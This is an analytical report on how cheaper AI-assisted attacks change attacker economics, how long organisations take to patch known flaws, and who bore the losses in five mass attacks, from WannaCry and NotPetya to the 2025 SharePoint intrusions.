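Murphy and Stone advise organisations to give one senior person authority over security, choose suppliers by their security record, measure how long fixes take to reach every machine, use AI tools to review their own code, and keep a complete list of their systems. Most of these steps lower an attacker's chance of success, which helps even if attacks keep getting cheaper. In the invented example, with attacks at $500, halving the chance of success to 5% raises the break-even take to $10,000 and makes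 10,000 targets unprofitable to attack. Murphy and Stone also want governments to pay part of the cost of security audits for small firms and to let people sue companies that lose their data through unreasonable security. They concede that the threat of lawsuits may have little effect on small organisations.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack with and without AI, estimating the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage. In its ransomware models, AI increases the number of attackers targeting small companies and greatly increases the number of successful attacks on them. The number of attackers targeting large companies hardly changes, and successful attacks on those companies rise only modestly.

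Their models of attacks on infrastructure gave a more mixed result, with AI drawing attackers towards large targets more than small ones. Most of the estimates came from language models posing as experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The ransomware result is a reasoned guess that is consistent with the break-even argument but adds no observations of real attackers.

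### Costs that AI does not cut

Small organisations were already victims long before AI could write exploits. Zeltser (2011), in *Long tail of potential data breach victims*, forecast that attackers would pursue small and mid-sized firms in bulk, and ransomware gangs later did so. For these firms, AI therefore mostly widens the range of attacks, from those any script could carry out to those that used to need a person's attention. Small firms may also be easier to attack than the invented example assumes, since it gives every target the same 10% chance. In a survey for the security company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026*, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before the criminals could lock their files or extort them, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

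Attackers also face costs after a break-in, which can keep some victims unprofitable even when breaking in costs less. A thief who steals bank passwords needs people to move the money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. Herley notes that each of these people is useful only once or twice, so recruiting them limits the business more than stealing passwords does. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim sends the money, but someone still has to negotiate, launder the payment and avoid arrest.

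Suppose that in the invented example these tasks cost $4,000 per successful attack, however much AI changes the other costs. When an attack costs $500, the break-even take then rises from $5,000 to $9,000, and about 11,000 targets are worth attacking instead of 20,000. Cheaper attacks still multiply the number of targets worth attacking, but by six instead of ten. The fixed cost matters most for small takes, because $4,000 is most of a $5,000 payment and almost none of a $5 million one.

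Extortionists also need victims to believe their promises. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they discovered that it had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15% paid when criminals had stolen data without locking any files.

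When more victims refuse to pay, the break-even take rises, just as it does when security improves. If the chance of getting paid in the invented example falls from 10% to 4%, a $500 attack needs a take of $12,500 to break even, and the number of targets worth attacking drops from 20,000 to 8,000.

Figures on ransomware fit the theory only in part. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the gangs' total income barely changed, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. We would expect this pattern from the invented example. But Chainalysis also found that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565, which The Record links to gangs concentrating on larger victims. A shift towards small victims should have lowered the median. A simpler explanation for the flat total is that only 28.8% of victims paid, down from 78.9%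 in 2022.

In *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025), Coveware argued that shrinking profits were pushing gangs to choose their victims more carefully. Its cases from the second quarter of 2026 fit that view. The median victim had 750 employees, 50% more than in the previous quarter. The average payment jumped to $1.88 million, although the median was only $150,000. A main cause was a gang called Silent Ransom, which attacked law firms by phoning their staff and posing as IT support, and in some cases by walking into the offices. These attacks were very labour-intensive but brought in large payments.

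Coveware's data comes mostly from companies that can afford to call for help, so it might not show a rise in attacks on very small firms. Even so, Coveware finds that smaller companies are more likely to be breached through unpatched flaws and compromised remote access, while large ones face more attacks aimed at employees' logins. If AI lowers the cost of exploiting known flaws faster than the cost of deceiving people, smaller firms stand to lose more.

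### The victim's loss and the attacker's take

Attackers choose victims by how much they can collect, which is a poor measure of the harm they cause. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but collected about $250,000 in ransom. Other people lost about $16,000 for every dollar the attackers received. Attackers don't bear these losses, so they have no reason to take them into account.

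Ordinary ransomware is less lopsided, but recovery often costs more than the ransom. Burrows (2026), in the Sophos article *AI-enabled attacks*, reports a median ransom payment of just under $700,000 and a mean recovery cost of $1.7 million. A Sophos manager adds the two figures to get an average cost of $2.4 million per attack, but that sum is unsound because it combines a median with a mean and treats every victim as if it had paid. A company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems, so refusals reduce the criminals' income more than they reduce the harm.

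The gap matters most for small victims, because some clean-up costs are about the same however much the attacker takes. Suppose each successful attack in the invented example also costs the victim $20,000 in repairs and lost work. When an attack costs $5,000, the 200 victims lose $69 million to the attackers and $4 million in clean-up. At $500, the 2,000 victims lose $92 million to the attackers and $40 million in clean-up. The attackers' income rises by a third, while the victims' total losses rise by about 80%, from $73 million to $132 million.

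The 1,800 new victims account for all of that increase. They hand over about $23 million to criminals and spend another $36 million on clean-up, so most of their loss benefits nobody. Chauvin guesses that intrusions run by AI could raise the cost of cybercrime for vulnerable people tenfold or more. In the example, criminals' earnings grow far less than that, but the number of victims who have to clean up grows tenfold.

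## How long do different systems stay unpatched?

Some systems receive a published fix within days, and others never do. Reported patching times differ even for similar systems, partly because some researchers track single machines while others track whole organisations, and because many averages leave out machines that nobody ever fixed.

### Systems that update themselves

Browsers come close to the best case for defenders. Firefox downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Most of the delay comes earlier, after a fix appears in Mozilla's public repository but before the release that contains it. Xiao and colleagues found that this delay had a median of 19 days for the 18 Firefox fixes in their tests. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and releases the most urgent fixes separately.

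Microsoft keeps its source code private, and most of its fixes become public only when it releases the updates containing them, on the second Tuesday of each month. After that, how long a computer stays unpatched depends on how quickly it installs the update. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that rolls out updates across an organisation in stages to limit the damage from a faulty one, typically takes seven days to deliver an update to 90% of enrolled devices. But many Windows fixes take effect only after a restart, which Autopatch doesn't force until day 11, so a computer that nobody restarts can stay vulnerable until then.

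Phones also update themselves, but a fix may pass through more companies before it reaches the user. Apple writes and delivers the fixes for its own phones. Google writes fixes for Android, and many phone makers then adapt and test them for each model before releasing them, so a phone can install every update the night it arrives and still be well behind.

### Company networks

Companies also run servers and network equipment that they can't restart whenever they like. The best-known figures on how long these systems stay unpatched come from the yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) of the US telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The figures cover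 about 13,000 organisations. They predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so that surge cannot explain the slowdown.

Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and supplied some of Verizon's data, reports a much shorter time. Its *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives a median of nine days from detecting a KEV to closing it, the same as a year earlier. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Qualys measures the time to fix each copy of a flaw, meaning one flaw on one machine. Verizon's wording suggests that it measures the time until an organisation has fixed a flaw everywhere. If a company updates 95 of its 100 machines within nine days and finds the last forgotten server on day 43, the typical copy took nine days or less and the company took 43.

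The same difference explains how organisations could fully fix only 26% of flaws while closing 91% of copies, as Qualys found for the latest year. If each copy had a 9% chance of staying open, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 copies of a flaw would close all of them only 27% of the time. Real machines are not independent, since one neglected office can account for many open copies, but the arithmetic shows how a small share of open copies can leave most flaws only partly fixed.

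The 9-day median has a more serious weakness, which Qualys acknowledges. It leaves out every copy that was still open when the data ended, which was 47 million of 527 million in the latest year. When Qualys followed all the copies, 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before.

In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026), head of threat research at Qualys, blames the increase on workload, arguing that defenders worked as fast as before but had 78% more copies to deal with. Verizon's data are consistent with this, as the median organisation had 16 KEVs to patch, up from 11, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026). Qualys also cites a fall in the average closing time, from 32.0 to 23.6 days, as evidence that defenders got faster. But the average covers only closed copies, and the share left open rose from 3.6% to 8.9%, so part of the fall may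 come from excluding more of the slowest cases.

Verizon's analysts suggest that there may be a limit to how fast organisations can patch, since at their best they fix only 30% to 40% of KEV copies in the first week after detection. This share barely changed over four years in the Qualys data. Tod Beardsley, who used to run vulnerability response at CISA, agrees in a commentary for runZero (2026) that it is unrealistic to expect a large company to deal with every KEV within a week.

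People probably limit patching speed more than technology does. Qualys found that on laptops and other user devices, where companies can install updates automatically, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days. The median was 116 days for one flaw in Veeam's backup software, 125 for one in Oracle's WebLogic server, and 232 for one in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment. Updating these systems often means taking down something the business depends on, so staff must test the update, get approval and wait for a scheduled outage. These medians come from 52 flaws that Qualys chose because it knew when attacks on them began, and it warns that the set may lean towards high-profile cases.

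The average time to fix the same flaws was much longer than the median. Half of the copies of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used programming framework, were closed within 49 days, but the average was 266 days. In *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Tenable, another scanning company that contributed to Verizon's report, found unfixed KEVs on more than half of machines in nearly every product category. The share was highest for development tools, followed by the software that runs virtual machines.

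Qualys and Tenable both sell products that promise to speed up patching, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Their raw counts are the best evidence on company networks, but small differences between them mean little. Qualys gives two figures for the share of copies that stay open for about three months: 12% for calendar year 2025 and 21% for the reporting year that ended in October 2025. Qualys calls the differences between its two sets of figures slight, but this one is nine percentage points.

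### Small firms and forgotten devices

The organisations in these datasets have someone scanning their machines for flaws, so they probably patch faster than organisations without such scans. Evidence on small firms is thinner. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* asked 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities whether they had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. Among large businesses, 73% did, compared with 56% of medium-sized businesses, 34% of all businesses and 20% of charities. Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so the 34% figure mainly describes very small firms.

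The question was about policy, and a firm may not follow its policy. A firm without one may still patch promptly, for instance because every laptop updates itself. Qualys found that a third of copies remain unpatched after 28 days, which seems at odds with 73% of large firms having a 14-day policy, although the two figures cover different companies and different sets of updates.

Other answers in the survey suggest why small firms would be slow to patch anything that doesn't update itself. The person responsible for security at a very small firm was usually the owner or a senior manager, and only 3% of these people worked in IT. Under a third of businesses had a list of their critical systems. About 44% of very small firms and 64% of small ones paid an outside security provider, so how fast they patch depends largely on how diligent that provider is. Large firms can have trouble updating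 too. One large manufacturer told the interviewers that its machines depended on software too old to meet the government's basic security standard, which requires regular updates.

Devices that never update stay open until somebody unplugs them, whether or not a fix exists.

### Why estimates of the time to exploit disagree

The safety of a 43-day patch gap depends on how soon attackers start using a flaw, and three security companies give very different figures for that. The gap would be fairly safe if attackers always took three months.

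| Source | Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median of 80 days | Publication of the CVE | First known attack | All 495 flaws added to its list in the first half of 2026, whatever their age |
| Rapid7 | Median of 5 days | Publication | CISA adds the flaw to its list | Flaws listed by CISA, reported alongside newly published serious flaws from 2025 |
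| Mandiant, part of Google | Mean of −7 days | Release of the fix | First attack | Exploited flaws, including zero-days, in 2025 |

VulnCheck's median, from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), is long partly because the list includes old flaws that attackers took up late. A 2019 flaw that criminals first use in 2026 adds an interval of about seven years to the data. The report's breakdown is more useful than the median. Of the 495 flaws, attackers used 116 by the day they were published, 75 within the following month and 148 only after more than a year. An owner who took the median as a deadline and patched on day 79 would have been too late for well over a third of the flaws.

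Rapid7 (2026) measures how soon CISA lists a flaw. The median was 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5. CISA lists only flaws already used in attacks, so the attacks began even earlier. But CISA's list is shorter than VulnCheck's and leans towards attacks that a US government agency notices. The median would also fall if CISA listed flaws faster, even if attackers did nothing differently.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that, on average, attackers began using a flaw seven days before its fix came out. A few early attacks can make this mean negative even when most owners had time to act. Suppose that attackers begin using nine flaws five days after the fix, and a tenth 182 days before it. Such a gap is plausible, since Qualys found that attackers had used one Windows flaw for 182 days before it became public. The mean for the ten flaws is about −14 days, although owners had five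 days to install nine of the ten fixes.

All three figures cover only the small minority of flaws with known attacks.

The estimates all show that time to exploitation is shrinking. VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025, and Google's mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. AI can have caused only part of the decline, since most of the fall in Google's figure came before models could write serious exploits. Fast exploitation has not clearly increased in 2026 either. Garrity counted about 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, in line with his counts for 2024 and 2025, and the share used by publication day fell from 29% to 23%. The drop in VulnCheck's median therefore seems to come mostly from flaws that took months or years to attract attackers.

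Patching is still useful when the average is negative, because more attackers usually follow the first. In 2025, at least two groups were using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing system, before the fix came out, and three more began afterwards. Slow patchers are also at risk when attackers start late. Attackers took 71 days to begin using the WebLogic flaw mentioned above, but the average time to fix it was 242 days.

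CISA has responded by shortening its deadlines. Its directive BOD 26-04 calls for US federal agencies to fix especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days, a fourteenth of Verizon's median.

### What earlier exploits add

The patch gap and the time to exploit together determine exposure, which here means the number of days on which a working exploit exists and a system still lacks the fix. In a simple model, the share of systems without the fix halves every *h* days after the fix comes out. If the exploit arrives on day *d*, the average exposure per system is:

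average exposure = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (*h* ÷ 0.693)

The first factor is the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit arrives. The second is how many more days those systems take, on average, to install the fix (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

A reasonable value of *d* is 30 days for the past, based on Mandiant's 2020 analysis, and one day for the present, because the models in Anthropic's tests needed only hours. If Autopatch reaches 90% of computers in seven days, the unpatched share halves about every two days. Verizon's median of 43 days can represent an ordinary company. The last row of the table is for a device that its owner never updates and keeps for five years after the flaw becomes public.

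| System | Exposure if the exploit arrives on day 30 | Exposure if it arrives on day 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Windows computer (*h* = 2) | Almost none | 2 days | 2 days |
| Ordinary company system (*h* = 43) | 38 days | 61 days | 23 days, or 60% |
| Device never patched in its last five years | 1,796 days | 1,825 days | 29 days, or under 2% |

The company's increase is large because 98% of its systems are unpatched on day 1 and 62% are still unpatched on day 30. In a well-managed fleet, almost every computer is patched by day 30, so an exploit that arrives then has almost no targets. Two days of exposure is new for such a fleet, but still short.

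Using 43 days somewhat overstates how long the company's typical machine stays unpatched, since Verizon seems to count the time to fix the last copy. In the Qualys data, the share of unpatched copies at first halves about every three weeks. With a half-life *h* of 21 days, exposure rises from 11 to 29 days.

The never-patched device gains the most days of exposure, 29 compared with the company system's 23, but the extra days add little to its risk. Suppose each day of exposure carries a 1% chance of a successful attack. If the exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 30, the company system's chance of a break-in rises from about 24% to 38%, and the managed computer's rises from almost zero to 2%. The never-patched device would almost certainly be broken into either way. On these assumptions, faster exploits do the most harm to those who patch at an ordinary pace, because they used to finish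 much of their patching before attackers arrived.

That result depends on attackers trying systems often. If the daily chance is only 0.01%, 29 more days add about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk for both the company system and the neglected device.

When exploits become cheaper, attackers can write them for more flaws, which raises the risk to neglected devices. Suppose a camera has 20 known flaws that will never be fixed, and each has an independent 2% chance that someone writes an exploit for it. The chance that at least one flaw is exploitable is 33%. If cheaper exploits raise the chance for each flaw to 10%, the camera's overall chance rises to 88%. Another exploit adds little risk to a device that attackers could already break into.

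The model also measures time from the day users can install the fix, which is too late for Firefox and other open-source software because the corrected code can be public before then. Suppose the code is public for 19 days before the release, and the unpatched share then halves every two days. An exploit that arrives one day after the code appears leaves the average user exposed for about 21 days, and about 18 of those days pass before anyone can update. If the release comes after seven days instead, exposure falls to about nine days. Browser makers can therefore do more for their users by releasing fixes sooner than by making installation faster.

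Autopatch's two-day figure is optimistic for a different reason. If nobody restarted their computer until the forced restart on day 11, attackers could use an exploit that arrived on day 1 for ten days. The true figure for a managed fleet is probably between two and ten days.

### The machines that stay open

In practice, the open share takes longer to halve as time passes, because the easy machines are patched first and the rest are harder to fix or have no clear owner. The Qualys data for the year to October 2025 show how much patching slows. The last column gives the time the open share would take to halve at its pace since the previous row.

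| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Copies still open | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | |
| 7 | 68.1% | 21 days |
| 28 | 35.0% | 22 days |
| 91 | 20.6% | 82 days |
| 182 | 13.4% | 147 days |
| 364 | 9.0% | 317 days |

The simple model fits the first month well, with a halving time of about three weeks. By the second half of the year the halving time is more than ten months, and over the last 84 days the share of copies closed rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Qualys concludes that organisations have in effect stopped working on the remaining copies, even though their own scanners still report them. It cites reasons such as unclear ownership, old systems that can't run the update, and machines too important to switch off. The end of the curve may be slightly too favourable, because Qualys had less than a full year of data on flaws that CISA listed late in the period.

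These slow machines account for most of the exposure. If the curve in the table replaces the steady halving, an exploit that arrives on day 30 gives an average of about 52 days of exposure within the first year, and one that arrives on day 1 gives about 67. The simple model with a three-week halving time gave 11 and 29. The earlier exploit adds a similar number of days in both calculations, about 16 and 18, but the slow machines make exposure much higher even when the exploit arrives on day 30. More than half of the 67 days fall after day 91, when a fifth of copies are still unpatched.

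The table counts time from the date CISA lists a flaw, which is often later than the release of the fix, so these totals are a rough guide to the problem and don't measure any one company's risk. They also treat every unpatched copy as equally reachable. An unpatched server behind several barriers is much safer than one that answers requests from the internet, and a company may have good reason to fix it last.

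Follina, a 2022 flaw that let a Word document run an attacker's commands through a Windows support tool, is an example of the same pattern. Qualys added up the days each affected machine stayed vulnerable and got about 33,000 machine-days for an average organisation with 400 affected machines. Attackers had been using Follina for a month before it became public, and that month, which faster patching could not have shortened, accounts for 36% of the total. Another 19% came in the 23 days after publication, when most of the fixing took place. The remaining 44% came later, from the about 170 machines that were still vulnerable.

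The attackers changed over the same period. Before publication they were mostly spies linked to China, who chose their targets. In the weeks afterwards, Russian military intelligence used Follina against more than 500 targets in Ukraine. Ransomware gangs and ordinary criminals came last, when the machines the organisation patched fastest were already safe. About 15 of its 400 machines were still vulnerable a year later.

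## Who was hurt in past mass attacks?

An unpatched system does no harm until someone attacks it. Official inquiries, company filings and economists' estimates let us trace who lost what in five mass attacks between 2017 and 2025. Many of the people who lost money, time or privacy did not own the vulnerable machines and could not have patched them.

### WannaCry

In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The WannaCry worm exploited the flaw on Friday 12 May, 59 days later by Xiao and colleagues' count. It locked files and demanded a ransom, and it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

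The fullest public account covers the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the worm locked staff out of computers at 34 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, some because they had shut down their email and other systems when no central advice reached them in time. The worm also locked computers at 595 family doctors' practices.

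Patients bore much of the harm. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England, which led the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494 including follow-up visits. At least 139 people with urgent referrals for possible cancer had an appointment cancelled. Nobody had calculated what the disruption cost the NHS, but the Department of Health told the auditors that no NHS organisation paid the ransom, so the attackers earned nothing from it.

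NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had sent the trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install Microsoft's fix, but it had no formal way to check whether they did and no power to make them. Before the attack it had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none passed.

About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. Some of these were MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available, but this does not mean XP was safer. More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, so they would have accounted for most infections even if each XP machine had been ten times as likely to be infected.

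Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust. The auditors had limited evidence on why larger trusts were more affected, but some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, and the worm spread automatically through big networks. Infection was not clearly related to official ratings of trusts' leadership.

Some organisations escaped through good practice and others through luck. National systems such as the NHS email service were not infected, and a well-managed firewall would have protected even a trust that had not patched its computers. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher triggered a kill switch in the worm, which stopped it from locking more machines. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes the worm reached earlier in the day. Trusts elsewhere may have had equally neglected computers and escaped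 because the worm arrived too late.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, 105 days after the fix came out, Russian military intelligence released another worm that used the same Windows flaw. Both worms relied on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April.

The NotPetya attackers targeted Ukraine by planting the malware in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. It infected most companies operating in the country, including subsidiaries of multinationals, and spread through their networks to offices around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered the files because the attackers had not designed it to keep track of the codes that would unlock them.

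Patching gave only partial protection. NotPetya could infect an unpatched computer, collect passwords from its memory and use them to break into patched ones (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). In a company that had updated 990 of its 1,000 computers, WannaCry could lock about ten, but NotPetya could spread from any one of those ten to the rest if it found an administrator's password there.

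The three economists, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, found that eight large listed companies reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion. The drug company Merck lost $670 million and could not fill orders for some vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Nuance, which sells a dictation service to hospitals, lost the most relative to its size. Its $92 million loss was 1.6% of its assets, compared with 0.7% for Merck.

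These companies' customers lost at least $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses, according to Crosignani and colleagues, who identified the customers from a database of almost a million supply relationships. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Most customers covered their losses with cash reserves and bank credit, so they did not have to cut investment or jobs. The economists found no significant losses among the companies' own suppliers or their customers' customers.

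The $7.3 billion is a rough figure. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported the study's first estimate, which the economists halved a year later. The study also leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, and hospitals, government agencies and private companies everywhere. The total therefore includes no losses in Ukraine, the country Russia meant to harm.

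Of the eight, the advertising group WPP lost the least, about $15 million. Its systems were not fully integrated, which limited the worm's spread and the company's losses.

### Log4Shell

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and programmers have built it into thousands of products. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the flaw came in with a feature that an outside contributor supplied in 2013. The volunteers lacked the resources for the kind of expert review that could have caught it.

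An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Five days later the volunteers began reviewing a fix in their public code repository. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on social media. The volunteers released the fix the next day.

Anyone could therefore have studied the fix for 11 days before users could install it. The Board found only one sign that someone exploited the flaw during that time. It was two days of activity in early December that looked like a test of the engineer's demonstration. The same delay would be more dangerous now that AI can turn a public fix into an exploit within hours.

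Less than two hours after the news came out, one technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems. Within five days, the internet company Cloudflare was recording 400 attempts per second. Some of this activity came from researchers counting vulnerable machines, but Akamai, another internet company, attributed about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious actors.

The best-documented harm was the extra work. Log4j has no customer list, so owners had to search their own systems for it and ask each supplier whether its products contained it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on this, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. By 28 December researchers had found four more flaws in Log4j, and the volunteers had to issue three further updates. The Board reports that the work delayed other tasks, including fixes for other flaws, and contributed to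 burnout among security staff. The work fell on organisations that took the flaw seriously, while those that did nothing avoided it but risked a break-in.

The Board found fewer break-ins than many experts had predicted. It knew of ransomware cases, hidden cryptocurrency mining and attacks by the Mirai botnet, but by July 2022 it had heard of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The huge repair effort may explain this, and poor records may explain some of it. The Board found no authoritative source on how often attackers had used the flaw, and many organisations did not track it. It also had no time to consult every sector, and warned that makers of medical devices, connected gadgets and home network equipment might have had a different experience. Its finding of low harm applies mainly to organisations with staff to look for intruders.

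The few organisations that already had a reliable list of their software and people free to act on it coped best. Where a supplier had not yet issued a fix, some owners blocked suspicious traffic or took the affected machines off the network. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### MOVEit

Organisations use MOVEit, made by Progress Software, to send each other files. In May 2023 a criminal gang called Cl0p used a zero-day in it to copy those files in bulk. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* dates the thefts to 27 May or earlier. Progress learned of the attack on the evening of 28 May, warned customers on 30 May and released a fix on 31 May, so customers had no fix to install for at least the first four days of the thefts.

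Cl0p threatened to publish the files it had copied, but did not lock any. Emsisoft thinks this was probably because copying alone let the gang steal from as many organisations as possible before the fix came out. Cl0p had attacked three other file-transfer products in the same way since 2020. According to Insurance Journal (2023), a senior CISA official said that many organisations installed the fix before the gang could reach them.

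Emsisoft, a security company, counted victims from breach notices, company filings and Cl0p's website. By June 2024 it had counted 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people, although the thieves had taken data from only hundreds of MOVEit installations. Suppliers account for much of the difference. Some organisations lost data because they used a vendor that used a contractor that used a subcontractor that used MOVEit. The pension provider TIAA, for example, lost the records of 2.6 million people through a breach at a supplier, PBI Research Services.

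Education made up 39% of the affected organisations, largely because of shared suppliers. Many universities lost data through the National Student Clearinghouse, and some lost it through several suppliers. Their students had no software to update and often had no reason to have heard of MOVEit.

Eighteen organisations each lost data on more than a million people, and together they account for about 68 million of the 95.8 million, or 71%. The largest loss was at Maximus, with 11.3 million people. Nuance, which NotPetya had hit six years earlier, lost the records of 1.2 million. These counts include some people more than once, and Emsisoft has no way to remove the duplicates.

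No reliable figure exists for the money lost. Emsisoft multiplies the number of affected people by $165, IBM's average cost per record in a data breach, and gets $15.8 billion, but presents this only as an illustration. That average may not apply to a breach this large, where a single supplier can lose millions of records in one theft.

The maker's own costs were small. In the first nine months of its 2024 financial year, which began six months after the attack, Progress Software spent a net $5 million on its response, less than 1% of its revenue. It still faces lawsuits and says in its 2025 annual report that it cannot yet estimate what they will cost.

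### The SharePoint attacks

Organisations can run SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, on their own servers or rent it as a hosted service, SharePoint Online. At a hacking contest in May 2025, researchers demonstrated two flaws that together let an outsider take over a server (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). Microsoft released fixes on 8 July.

Attackers may have first tried to exploit the SharePoint flaws on 7 July, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), which names three groups based in China. Two work for the Chinese state and mainly steal information. The third began installing ransomware on victims' networks on 18 July, when the campaign was already spreading widely.

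Security companies disagree about how much the 8 July fix helped. Rapid7 reports that attackers quickly switched to variants that got around it, which would mean that owners who had patched promptly were still exposed until Microsoft issued stronger updates around 20 July. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* at first described new flaws too, but the company later concluded that the attackers had used the original flaws on servers without the July fix. Microsoft's description of the attacks it observed also names the original flaws, which supports the correction. Under either account, owners who updated after a break-in also had to replace the server's secret keys, because the intruders had stolen them and could use them to return.

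Eye Security scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July and found 396 compromised systems, about 1.5% of the servers scanned, at 145 organisations in 41 countries (*SharePoint Attacks*, 2025). Press reports, including Pakistan Today's *Cyber campaign hits 400 firms using Microsoft SharePoint* (2025), put the number of organisations at about 400, which seems to be the number of systems. Eye Security's counts are probably too low, because its chief hacker said that many attacks left no detectable trace.

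Government bodies accounted for 30% of the infections and education for 13%. According to CyberScoop, the victims included the US Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the operator of California's electricity grid. Eye Security sees this mix as a strong sign that spies chose their targets. That is plausible given who the attackers were, but governments and universities may also be more likely than other organisations to run their own SharePoint servers. Little is public about what the intruders took or how it harmed the victims.

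Customers of SharePoint Online were safe because it did not have the flaws. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) advised owners who could not secure their own servers to disconnect them from the internet. Using a hosted service does not guarantee safety, since Cl0p attacked the hosted version of MOVEit as well as the copies that customers ran themselves.

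### Did the slowest patchers lose most?

| Attack | When it came | What fell | Who lost | Who escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days after the fix | Unpatched Windows computers | In England, hospitals and their patients | Owners who had patched or had sound firewalls, and those the worm reached after the kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 105 days after the fix | Networks linked to Ukrainian offices, including patched computers | Ukraine, multinationals and their customers | Firms with no such link; separate networks limited the damage |
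| Log4Shell, 2021 | A day before the fix, apart from one apparent test | Products containing Log4j; number unknown | Mainly staff who had to find and repair it | Organisations with a full list of their software coped best |
| MOVEit, 2023 | At least 4 days before the fix | File-transfer servers, including hosted ones | 95.8 million people, mostly through a few large organisations | Customers who patched before Cl0p reached them |
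| SharePoint, 2025 | First attempts a day before the fix, mass attacks about 10 days after | Servers that organisations ran themselves | Government bodies, schools and universities, among others | Users of the hosted service |

Of these attacks, WannaCry best fits the claim that those who patch slowest lose most. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported copies of Windows. But a two-month delay in patching was not unusually long, judging by the Qualys data from 2025.

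In the other cases, patching speed explains less of the loss. NotPetya spread to patched computers, and the first victims of MOVEit had no fix to install. With Log4Shell, the organisations that patched bore much of the known cost.

Patching quickly lowers the chance that a system is compromised, but the size of the loss depends on what the system holds and who relies on it. Suppose a small charity takes months to patch and has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 people's records, while a large data processor patches within days and has a 1% chance of losing 10 million. The charity's expected loss is 200 records, and the processor's is 100,000. The people whose records the processor holds can do nothing to reduce that figure, and its clients can reduce it only by sending less data or choosing another supplier.

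Most of this harm was spillover. In WannaCry it fell on patients, in NotPetya on business customers, and in the MOVEit attack on customers' customers. A company that protects only its own machines can still lose heavily this way.

Profit explains only some of these attacks. As the break-even rule predicts, Cl0p used one exploit against many targets and skipped the slow work of locking files. But Russian military intelligence wanted to cripple Ukraine, and most of the SharePoint attackers wanted secrets. A cheaper exploit helps attackers like these by freeing skilled staff for more operations, not by making more victims profitable. Those operations can hit small organisations by accident, as the 2017 attack hit companies far from Ukraine.

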